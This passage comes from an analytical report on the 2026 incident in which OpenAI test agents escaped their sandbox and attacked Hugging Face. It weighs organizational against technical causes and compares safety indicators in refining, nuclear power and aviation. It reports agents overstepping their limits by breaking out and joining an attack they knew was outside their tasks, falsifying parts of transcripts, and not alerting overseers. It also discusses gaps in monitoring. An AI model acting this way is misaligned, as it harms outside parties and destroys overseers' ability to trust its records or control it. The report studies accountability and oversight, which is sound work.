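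Responsibility was also divided by subject. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. A security engineer who finds a vulnerability will usually ask how to fix it, while an alignment researcher might ask why the model was looking for one. On July 5, it was more important to find out why the model was looking, because a model that keeps looking may find another vulnerability.

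It is unclear who had the authority to stop the test on June 27. OpenAI says only that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary. It has not said whom they advised, whether they could have stopped the test themselves, or what would have justified stopping it. The test continued by default, even though the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. This resembles the reversed burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe, although nobody is known to have argued for stopping the test.

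The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time. A test of hacking ability is supposed to make models behave like hackers, so it will probably set off security alarms even when nothing is wrong. Letting one more test continue would be understandable if staff saw 300 such alerts a month and none led to harm, but much harder to defend if they saw only three. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts or said how often staff stopped a test.

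The lack of monitoring is a clearer example of a latent condition. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning models produce as they work. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the tests.

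OpenAI had a good reason to remove some of its usual safeguards, since it wanted to measure everything the models could do. But monitoring need not interfere with that measurement, because software can read a model's reasoning without blocking its actions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favorable. OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior while investigating the incident, so the monitors may do better on this case than on an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June 27 alert did not prevent the break-in two weeks later.

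There is also some evidence of production pressure. Months before the incident, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

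OpenAI later acknowledged a gap in monitoring, so the employees' concern seems well founded. It is less certain that OpenAI left the gap open because of deadlines, since the Times saw the messages but has not published them in full, and the employees were anonymous. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the story. Employees also told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions.

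Other patterns fit less well. There is little public evidence that OpenAI had scattered its experts or treated safety paperwork as a formality before the incident. Normalization of deviance fits only partly. Like NASA's booster engineers, OpenAI found a local cause on July 5, fixed it and carried on. But those engineers knew about the earlier damage and had accepted it, whereas OpenAI's leaders at that point apparently did not know about the earlier signs.

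### The case for technical causes

In its accounts, OpenAI puts more weight on software flaws and the models themselves than on organization. The company had tested its isolated environment, but the models escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. After staff closed one route, the models found others. Even with a better reporting line, the security team could not have learned of a flaw that the software's developer had not found.

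The models were also unusually persistent. The main test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had previously solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI also found that some training had rewarded models for cheating, which may have made them more willing to look for forbidden shortcuts.

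Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from tests too, according to 杨. These companies have different structures and managers, which suggests a common technical cause. But they also compete and face similar deadlines. OpenAI had the most known incidents, although companies differ in how hard they look for such behavior and how much they publish.

The technical explanation is convincing about how the models got out, but less so about why the tests were still running. Staff could have stopped the test on June 27 without knowing about an undiscovered flaw, because they had already seen agents misusing an internal service. People also chose the tasks, the training rewards and the level of monitoring. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks, but it had reason to check whether the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved could be solved at all.

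OpenAI would probably have prevented the July 11 break-in if it had halted the test on June 27 and kept similar tests off until someone understood the agents' behavior. The agents that carried out the break-in began their work after tests resumed on July 7. A halt might not have prevented a later break-in, since models had also reached the internet from training runs in May. OpenAI would still have needed to use the pause to find out what the models were doing.

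### Did the merger of safety and research contribute?

News that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organizations came around July 10, just before the break-in. Before that news, the team had seen the warning signs in May, on-call staff had let the June test continue, and managers had resumed testing, so the merger announcement cannot have caused any of these. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team came later, at the end of July.

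The merger could have mattered earlier if employees had known it was coming and the uncertainty distracted them. Altman's reported handover of safety oversight in the spring might also have changed how executives treated warnings. There is no public evidence that either affected the decisions in May, June or early July.

It is also hard to see what the merger could have disrupted after July 10. OpenAI's shorter account describes no alert that a distracted manager could have missed between the restart of the tests and July 19. After the July 19 alert, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face within about a day. This response was much stronger than the one in June, but the evidence was also much more alarming, so the difference doesn't show that the merger helped.

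Both sides of the dispute over the merger can cite the incident. On July 5, security staff lacked information that another team had, and closer contact between teams might solve that problem. But if executives did tell worried employees that tests had to keep to a schedule, those employees needed someone outside the delivery chain who could overrule that answer.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most specific organizational remedy is a rule that staff must pause work unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of an important security boundary, the system pages someone at any hour, and on-call staff may end the experiment immediately. Engineers are also working on a way to end experiments automatically if nobody answers the page.

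OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behavior to its incident response plan. The procedure will set out which behaviors staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that staff did not always know who held these powers.

The value of these changes depends on which moment in the timeline they would have affected:

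| Moment | Relevant change | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees warning signs in May | Employees' observations follow a set route for escalation | Uncertain: the team must first recognize the behavior as serious |
| On-call staff review the June 27 alert | Work pauses unless the alarm is false | The test stops, if the alert counts as severe |
| Tests resume on July 7 | Somebody must approve a restart | Uncertain: that person must know about the earlier alerts |
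| Agents regain internet access on July 8 | Monitors cover tests of highly capable models that use tools | Staff probably learn of it sooner |

The June 27 decision is the best argument for the new rule. The responders had traced the alarm to real misuse, which under the new rule would normally mean a pause, however harmless the activity seemed. But for the rule to cover such cases, OpenAI has to define "severe" broadly enough to include an attempt that has not yet hurt anyone.

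To stop a model, staff also have to know where it is running. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident, but it found and shut down another version on July 29. It is now building tools that can find and halt every test of a given type at once.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal model uses that involved tools, and most other uses. The quick alarm on September 20 is evidence that the new system can work. The warning signs in May are a harder case, because a person noticed something odd and had to decide whether to tell anyone.

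### What outsiders have added

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but continued anyway.

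Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). At Thiokol and NASA, by contrast, some of the people doing the work had objected. A developer that replaces employees with agents may lose some of these informal warnings unless it trains the agents to give them.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Monitors and accident investigators depend on such records, so a developer needs a copy that its models can't alter.

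METR's investigation provides little evidence about management. OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents during training were outside its scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but stands by its conclusions.

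Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious omission for anyone studying organizational causes. Vaughan could explain NASA's decisions because she had documents showing what people believed at the time, whereas the public has only a sentence or two about the June 27 decision.

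In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue." They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behavior and neglect managers' decisions may end up helping OpenAI defend itself. The warning is sound, but investigators still have to study the models, because what managers should have done depends partly on what they could have expected the models to do.

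Other critics blame OpenAI's culture. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of its launch safety reports, resigned and called the culture "broken" in an essay for The Atlantic, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as models become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's argument fits the repair and restart in early July, but he describes the company's general approach and does not identify who made a mistake.

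A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI may affect whether employees report future warnings. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the incident investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the incident.

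Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to enforce such rules. But the three wrote that current employees had become "afraid to speak." If that is true, the dismissals could undermine the new escalation procedure, which depends on employees reporting what they see.

Official investigators may learn more about the decisions made between May and July. Nguyen and colleagues write that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A subpoena could produce emails and records of alerts that OpenAI has not published, but a company facing legal penalties may discourage its staff from speaking freely.

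METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with access to run the models and examine training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would help explain the agents' behavior, but to explain the June 27 decision, investigators would also need to interview the on-call staff and see their instructions.

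## Which early-warning measures do other industries use, and how well do they work?

At OpenAI, the response to the early signs of the July 2026 break-in depended on who happened to see them and whom they told. Refineries, nuclear plants and airline inspectors try to leave less to chance by counting things such as failed alarms and overdue repairs. Some also decide in advance how high or low a count must be before somebody has to act.

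### One alarm, two kinds of measure

Suppose a chemical site stores flammable liquid in tanks, each with an alarm that should sound before the tank overflows. A lagging indicator counts failures that have happened, such as alarms that failed to sound. A leading indicator tracks the work that keeps the alarms reliable, such as the share of alarm tests that technicians finish on time. If the technicians fall behind, that share should drop before a tank overflows.

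Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) pairs leading and lagging indicators in its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). Managers first list what could go wrong and which controls prevent it. For each control, they describe what success would look like, then choose one lagging indicator of that success and at most two leading indicators of the activities it most depends on. The guide's worked example is a tank storage site with ten control systems, including maintenance, staff competence, alarms and changes to equipment.

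Each leading indicator also has a tolerance, such as no more than 5 percent of tests overdue. Senior managers set the tolerance, not the person responsible for the tests, and somebody must follow up every breach.

Comparing the two indicators can show what kind of problem a site has. If technicians finish every test on time but alarms keep failing, HSE concludes that the control is probably ineffective. If tests are late but the failure count is low, HSE suggests that managers have probably chosen a leading indicator too far removed from what matters.

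Managers should be careful about dismissing late tests on those grounds, because the guide's failure count for alarms includes those that fail during testing. If 10 of a site's 100 alarms are faulty, testing them all would reveal 10 failures, but testing half would reveal about five. The lagging indicator would improve while the site left more faulty alarms in service. Counting the share of tested alarms that fail would avoid this.

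### What BP's injury record missed

After the Texas City explosion, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had greatly improved its injury rates, but that this had given it "a false sense of confidence" that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

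Injury rates mostly count what Reason called individual accidents, such as falls, so a campaign to make people hold the handrail can lower them without making a tower any less likely to overflow. Whewell, writing from an offshore regulator's perspective in *Performance Indicators*, said that even the best measures of occupational safety "will not deliver effective control of major hazard risks." On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, BP executives were visiting the rig partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without a lost-time accident.

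The Baker panel found serious weaknesses at all five BP refineries it examined, including tolerance of unsafe practices and apparent complacency about major risks. It did not investigate what caused the Texas City explosion, and it could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. None of the other four refineries had suffered a disaster on that scale. An inspector who had found these weaknesses in 2004 would have been right to worry about BP but could not have predicted which refinery would explode or when.

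### Four tiers for refineries

After investigating Texas City, the CSB wanted the whole industry to have better measures than injury rates. In 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the steelworkers' union to write a standard together. Slides by Keim, who presented the standard for API, show that all three unions on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010.

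The standard sorts events into four tiers. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, gives the thresholds from the 2016 edition:

| Tier | What a company counts | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks and fires with serious effects, such as a death, an injury that keeps someone off work, or at least $100,000 in direct costs from a fire | The public |
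| 2 | Lesser leaks and fires, such as those that cause a minor recordable injury or cost $2,500 to $100,000 | The public |
| 3 | Near misses that put a protective system to the test | The company |
| 4 | How well people carry out routine safety work, such as inspections and training | The company |

The tiers assume that small events come before large ones, so a rise in small events may signal that a large one is near. AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* states this assumption openly. The assumption is more plausible for leaks than for injuries, since a small leak and a large one can come from the same corroded pipe. But a refinery with few small leaks could still have a major accident because of one badly designed drum.

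The figures meant for the public cover harm already done, while the earliest warnings stay inside the company, so outsiders get the less useful data. CCPS reasonably justifies this on the grounds that Tier 4 measures are so site-specific that comparing them would be misleading. The drafting committee also had few members likely to press for more disclosure. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee lacked regulatory agencies, environmental groups and community leaders. The board still accepted the third edition, which requires companies to weight events by severity, as an adequate response.

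### Thresholds for nuclear plants

American nuclear plants disclose more. Since 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has collected performance indicators from every plant each quarter, had its own inspectors check them, and posted most of the results online. Each indicator is green unless it crosses a threshold. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* lists the thresholds, including these:

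| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's worth | More than 3 | More than 6 | More than 25 |
| Drill and emergency tasks that staff performed correctly and on time | Under 90% | Under 70% | None |
| Key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event in the past two years | Under 80% | Under 60% | None |

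Some indicators have no red level because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk data. The drill figures are leading indicators. The shutdown count falls between leading and lagging, because a shutdown means that normal operation failed but also that a safety system worked.

The NRC's response depends on how many thresholds a plant has crossed and on what inspectors have found. One or two white results bring an extra inspection. Three white results in the same area, or one yellow, bring a broader inspection and a meeting with senior managers. A red result brings more intensive inspection and an improvement plan, and the NRC does not let a plant operate if it judges the plant's overall performance unacceptable. Managers know beforehand what a bad result will lead to and have less room to argue about whether it matters.

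The system missed a serious problem in its early years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of metal to hold in the coolant. The plant's indicators had been green, and the NRC had considered the plant a good performer. The current indicator for coolant leaks counts only leaks whose source the operator has identified, so a small, untraced leak would not affect it.

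The NRC responded in 2006 by giving safety culture a larger part in its inspections. Inspectors label many findings with an underlying weakness, such as poor use of procedures. Under the NRC manual of October 2024, six findings with the same label in 12 months make a "theme," as do 20 findings about human performance in general. The NRC reviews these counts every six months. If the same theme appears in three reviews in a row, the NRC opens a formal issue, and if the issue persists, it may ask the plant for an independent assessment of its safety culture.

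The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a lower threshold for flagging fear of speaking up than for flagging other problems. One finding is enough if it affected more than one person, and so is an official letter warning that a plant has discouraged workers from raising concerns. But the commission allows the plant four reviews instead of three before opening an issue, because trust takes time to rebuild.

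This method has the advantage of starting from what inspectors have found, instead of asking whether a company's culture seems good. But it is slow, because at least a year passes between when a theme first appears and when it becomes a formal issue. The counts also depend on how hard inspectors look. In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, will cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency also expects to document fewer minor findings. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new numerical thresholds that inspectors apply early when deciding whether an issue counts.

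Suppose a plant would have received eight findings with the same label under the old system. If findings fall in proportion to hours, it will now receive about five. Unless the NRC lowers its threshold of six findings, it will no longer identify a theme at the plant, even though nothing there has changed.

The NRC justifies the cuts by arguing that plants have improved. In an NRC vote, one commissioner cited long declines in emergency shutdowns, serious findings and events that could have led toward a damaged reactor core. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. This may well reflect good performance, but the categories are little help in ranking plants when 95 percent of them are in the top one. A September 2026 letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee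 (2026) questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many recent reforms. Management of change requires a nuclear company to answer the same question about its own reorganizations.

### Measures of organizational strain

Some measures apply to almost any organization because they show whether people have enough time and experience to do their safety work. At BP's refineries, the Baker panel found high overtime, frequent changes of plant manager, and so many well-meant initiatives from headquarters that they overloaded the staff.

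| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue maintenance and inspections | Work is growing faster than the staff | Managers can clear a backlog by moving the due dates | Insiders |
| Overdue corrective actions | Known hazards remain | Staff can close an action without fixing the problem | Insiders |
| Overtime | Tired people, or too few of them | Salaried staff may not record their hours | Insiders |
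| Vacancies in safety posts | Nobody is doing a task | A company can abolish the post | Mostly insiders, though job advertisements give hints |
| Turnover | Experience is leaving | A low average can hide the loss of one critical expert | Insiders, except for well-known departures |
| Overdue change reviews | Changes are outrunning the checks on them | A review can be punctual and shallow | Insiders |
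| Staff surveys | People distrust managers or fear speaking up | Frightened people may not answer honestly | Insiders, unless someone publishes the results |

The British defence ministry abolished its post of chief engineer before the Nimrod crash, which removed a safety post without creating a vacancy.

Two of the published measures seem especially good at revealing production pressure. HSE suggests tracking how often managers authorize an equipment change before workers make it, since late approvals show where haste may have created a danger. CCPS suggests measuring the share of its operating time that a plant runs with a safety-critical item out of order, either because someone chose to keep it running or because they did not know about the fault. If a refinery unit runs for 8,000 hours in a year and has a broken shutdown valve for 400 of them, the figure is 5 percent.

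CCPS recommends that companies keep surveys anonymous and compare the results with their own earlier ones rather than with another company's. If the share of a company's staff who trust the procedures fell from 80 to 60 percent, that would be worrying, but if one company scored 60 percent and another 80, the first might only have franker employees.

### Airlines that grow, merge or run short of money

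Airline inspectors can use public signs, such as a doubled fleet, a merger announcement or a bankruptcy, to decide where to look more closely. ValuJet's rapid growth and its 1996 crash led the FAA to re-examine its inspections, especially of airlines less than five years old, according to a joint review by the agency and the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 1998).

The FAA later gave its inspectors scored checklists called decision aids. One covers an airline's finances and another covers growth, shrinkage and other transitions. A worrying result should lead inspectors to visit more often or focus on areas such as maintenance and training.

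The FAA's tools for spotting risk at airlines did not work well in practice. CFO's *Report Faults FAA Oversight Regional Airlines* (2018) reports the inspector general's findings on Republic Airways, a regional carrier that filed for bankruptcy in 2016. FAA inspectors knew that the airline's share price had collapsed and that it had cut flights for lack of pilots, but they did not think these signs meant greater risk. They changed their surveillance little even after the bankruptcy. The inspector general found the tools confusing and subjective, and many inspectors were reluctant to use the financial tool because they did not know how to judge a company's accounts. Inspectors also had no good baseline for comparison, so the inspector general recommended filling in the checklists periodically and keeping the old ones.

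The inspectors may have been right about Republic, which went through bankruptcy without a fatal crash, but they had no sound way to tell.

The FAA oversees airline mergers more firmly than rapid growth because it has to approve the combined airline. Two airlines can merge their finances in a day, but they must keep separate operating certificates until the FAA is satisfied they can fly under one set of procedures. United and Continental closed their merger in October 2010 and received a single certificate at the end of November 2011, about 14 months later. Until then, their pilots and mechanics worked under separate rules. A merger therefore requires the FAA to make a decision at a definite point, whereas rapid growth may never require one.

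Aviation is only a partial precedent for judging a company from outside. Inspectors used public signs to decide where to look, but they relied on their legal right to enter the hangar and read the records to find out whether training or maintenance had suffered.

### Do the measures predict accidents?

Nobody has shown that any of these systems can predict a major accident at a particular site, and this is very hard to show because such accidents are so rare. Suppose nine in ten of America's 95 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident per year, and the rest have ten times that risk. The fleet would then average one major accident about every 55 years. Even if an indicator identified the dangerous plants perfectly, researchers would have to wait about 280 years for five accidents to test it on.

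Researchers therefore usually test indicators against more common events. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents the following year, particularly if they were small. A 5-percentage-point increase in an airline's operating margin was associated with a roughly 5 percent lower accident rate. This supports watching airlines in financial trouble, but the effect is too small to be of much use in judging a single airline.

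Some evidence supports staff surveys too. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, compared survey results from 97 percent of American nuclear plants with other measures of safety. Plants with better survey results tended to do better on some of those measures in the same year. The link with the following year's performance, which matters more for an early warning, was less consistent.

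Some poor safety survey results are a reaction to accidents that have already happened, which also makes the surveys harder to use as early warnings. *Safety climate and injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier research and found a correlation of about −0.24 between workers' views of their organization's safety and later injuries, so those views accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in injuries. Past injuries predicted workers' views slightly better, with a correlation of about −0.29.

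Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality risk estimates provide perspectives about airline safety*, found that large American airlines with more non-fatal incidents in the early 1990s tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. This contradicts the idea that small events predict large ones, though there were few fatal crashes, so the result may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that airlines that encourage staff to report problems record more incidents and fix more of their causes. If so, a sudden fall in reports could be a worse sign than a rise.

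The Institution of Chemical Engineers recommends tracking both kinds of indicator but warns that neither predicts the future. This evidence is consistent with that view. A site with many overdue repairs has a problem worth fixing whether or not it would have led to an explosion, so a manager can act on the number of overdue repairs without proof that it predicts disasters.

### When people are paid for good numbers

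A measure becomes less reliable when somebody's income depends on it. Walter Cardin was a safety manager for a contractor at three nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility. According to the US Department of Justice, he helped his employer collect about $2.5 million in safety bonuses by concealing or misclassifying more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, between 2004 and 2006. In 2013, a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

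Bonuses can also distort priorities without any fraud. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, although nine of its employees had died on the rig that year. It paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. The formula mainly measured how often incidents occurred, so one catastrophe hardly affected the result. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

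Leading indicators are often easier to manipulate than injury counts, because a manager can postpone a due date more easily than hide a serious injury. CCPS says a good indicator should be independent of pressure to achieve a particular result, which is a reason not to include overdue actions in anyone's bonus formula. It also helps if outsiders check the figures and honest reporting brings little penalty. At nuclear plants, inspectors verify what the utilities report, and NRC's *ROP Framework* generally reserves fines for offenses such as deliberate misreporting and retaliation against workers who raise concerns. A utility that honestly reports a white result can usually expect an extra inspection but no fine.

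## Which signs of declining safety could outsiders see at an AI developer?

Nuclear inspectors can compare a utility's figures with its records. Journalists, researchers and customers have no right to do this at an AI developer, so they rely on announcements, test reports, employees' accounts and legally required disclosures. These sources can contain signs that safety work is getting worse, but each sign could also have an innocent explanation.

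### Seven signs

| Sign | Where outsiders can find it | Baseline | Innocent explanation | How a developer could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies and turnover in named safety posts | Announcements, job advertisements, news reports | Earlier turnover in the same posts, and in research posts | People get promoted, tire or start companies | Abolish the post, or give the title to someone with another full-time job |
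| Safety's share of staff | Rarely published; rough counts from online profiles | The same company a year earlier, with the same definition | Sales staff grew faster than the testing workload | Relabel engineers as safety staff |
| Time from final model to release | Outside testers' statements | The developer's last comparable model | Better automation, or a minor update | Start the clock at an early version |
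| Late or missing test reports | Publication dates | Release day | A limited, experimental release | Call the model experimental, or publish a thin report on time |
| Overdue promises | Safety frameworks, blog posts, public pledges | The date the company set | Events made the plan obsolete | Make promises without dates |
| Incident-response times | Incident reports | Earlier incidents of similar severity | This incident was harder to detect | Start the clock when staff confirm the incident |
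| Staff warnings | News reports, testimony, open letters | Earlier warnings, adjusted for the size of the staff | More press interest, or a personal dispute | Use restrictive contracts, or punish one critic to quiet the rest |

Some turnover is normal. If a company has ten senior safety posts and people stay in each for two years on average, five posts will get new holders in a typical year. A count of changes also doesn't show who the new holders are. Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's responsible scaling officer in October 2024, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the cofounder Sam McCandlish as the holder in November 2026. McCandlish had also held the post before Kaplan, so this change put an experienced person back in it.

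Late test reports are probably the most useful sign in the table, because anyone can compare a report's date with the model's release date. Google and xAI published model cards weeks after releasing models in 2025. The main difficulty is that developers decide which models need a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model, which may have been reasonable.

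Testing time is harder to observe. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, although it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If METR got only five days with a comparable successor, outsiders would have reason to ask why. Company statements about testing may also leave out how long testers had. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. METR's complaint about its short time with o3 does not contradict this, because a tester can receive the right version but have too little time to test it.

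The time between a final model and its release may also be becoming less informative. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Measuring from the date on which most employees got access would be better, but developers don't routinely publish that date.

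Outsiders can easily check promises that have deadlines. xAI set itself a deadline of May 2025 for its safety framework and published it in August. OpenAI gave no deadline for its review of how staff responded to the July incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is late.

OpenAI's response times appear to have improved, but the figures for its July and September incidents measure different things. The company took about a week to learn of the July break-in, which is how long people needed to understand what had happened. In September, its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which is how long software took to notice something. Outsiders would need both times for both incidents to tell whether the company now responds faster.

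### Do safety rules follow the evidence or the competition?

Revisions to frameworks are another sign, because developers publish each version and explain some of the changes. Barkett and colleagues suggest that if a developer is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become better defined or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, they expect its revisions to follow competitive events, its wording to become more permissive, and clauses that let it relax its rules because of rivals to become entrenched. They propose coding many revisions and comparing them with the dates of incidents and rivals' moves, but have not yet done so.

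OpenAI's rewrite of its framework in August 2026 looks like learning so far, because it followed new safety evidence from the July incident and early tests of Astra, and OpenAI was slowing its own work at the time. But the content of the finished rules matters more than what prompted the rewrite. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Keeping or widening that clause would be evidence of erosion.

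Anthropic's February 2026 revision looks more like erosion. The company weakened its commitment to pause, citing competition, and both the reason and the direction of the change fit what Barkett and colleagues predict for normalization. But the revision also strengthened another rule by introducing Risk Reports, in which Anthropic periodically argues that its models are safe. Outsiders have since used those reports to criticize the company.

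Dates alone cannot show why a developer changed a safety threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among recent changes to the company's policy. METR later concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold by July. A developer might rewrite a threshold at such a time because it had learned how to define the danger, or because the old wording was about to become inconvenient. To tell which, outsiders would need to compare the old and new texts line by line.

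The test also depends partly on what companies admit. Anthropic wrote openly about competition, but a less candid developer could make the same change and attribute it to new research. Using dates instead of stated reasons avoids this problem, but rivals release models so often that nearly every revision comes soon after a release. If notable rival models came out at random times, every two weeks on average, about 88 percent of revisions would fall within 30 days after a release even if competition had no influence on them. Barkett and colleagues call their test a "partial discriminator," which seems right. It could become informative after dozens of revisions from several developers, especially if the people classifying the changes did not know which company had made them.

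### How much should one sign change anyone's mind?

The weight of a sign depends on how much more often it appears at companies where safety is eroding than at those where it isn't. In an example with invented numbers, safety is eroding at 300 of 1,000 AI developers. Before seeing any evidence about a particular developer, an observer should put the probability that its safety is eroding at 30 percent.

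Now suppose 60 percent of the developers where safety is eroding lose a safety leader within a year, compared with 40 percent of the others, which makes a departure 1.5 times as likely where safety is eroding. If safety is eroding at 300 of 1,000 developers, then 180 of those and 280 of the others lose a safety leader. An observer who learns of such a departure should raise the estimated chance of erosion from 30 percent to 39 percent (180 out of 460), so most developers that lose a safety leader are still sound.

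Suppose next that 40 percent of the eroding developers fail to publish a test report on time, compared with 10 percent of the others, and that within each group these failures are unrelated to the departures. Among the developers that lost a leader, 72 eroding ones and 28 others would miss the deadline. The probability of erosion therefore rises to 72 percent for a developer with both signs.

Outsiders should count good signs as well as bad ones. If the leader left but the report came out on time, 108 eroding developers and 252 others would fit the description, so the probability that a given one is eroding would fall back to 30 percent.

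The two signs may also share a harmless cause, such as the departing leader being the person who usually finished the report. If 30 percent of the sound developers that lost a leader also published the report late, the two signs together would raise the suspicion to only 46 percent. Five news stories about one reorganization should also count as roughly one sign.

Watching many signs also makes false alarms likely. If each of ten signs has a 20 percent chance of appearing at a sound company in a given year, and the signs are independent, at least one will appear in 89 percent of years. Observers should therefore write down beforehand which signs they will watch and what would count as a change.

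Nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers. A single resignation is probably weak evidence, since people leave jobs for many reasons. A document showing that staff skipped a required test would be much stronger evidence, because it would show the failure itself.

### Company ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers on many signs. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

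These grades help compare what companies have published and promised, but are less useful for detecting decline. They predate the July incident and most of the 2026 reorganizations. They also rely partly on companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more without changing its safety work. Because each grade averages many topics, a better whistleblowing policy could offset a loss of testing time.

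### What developers have to disclose

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
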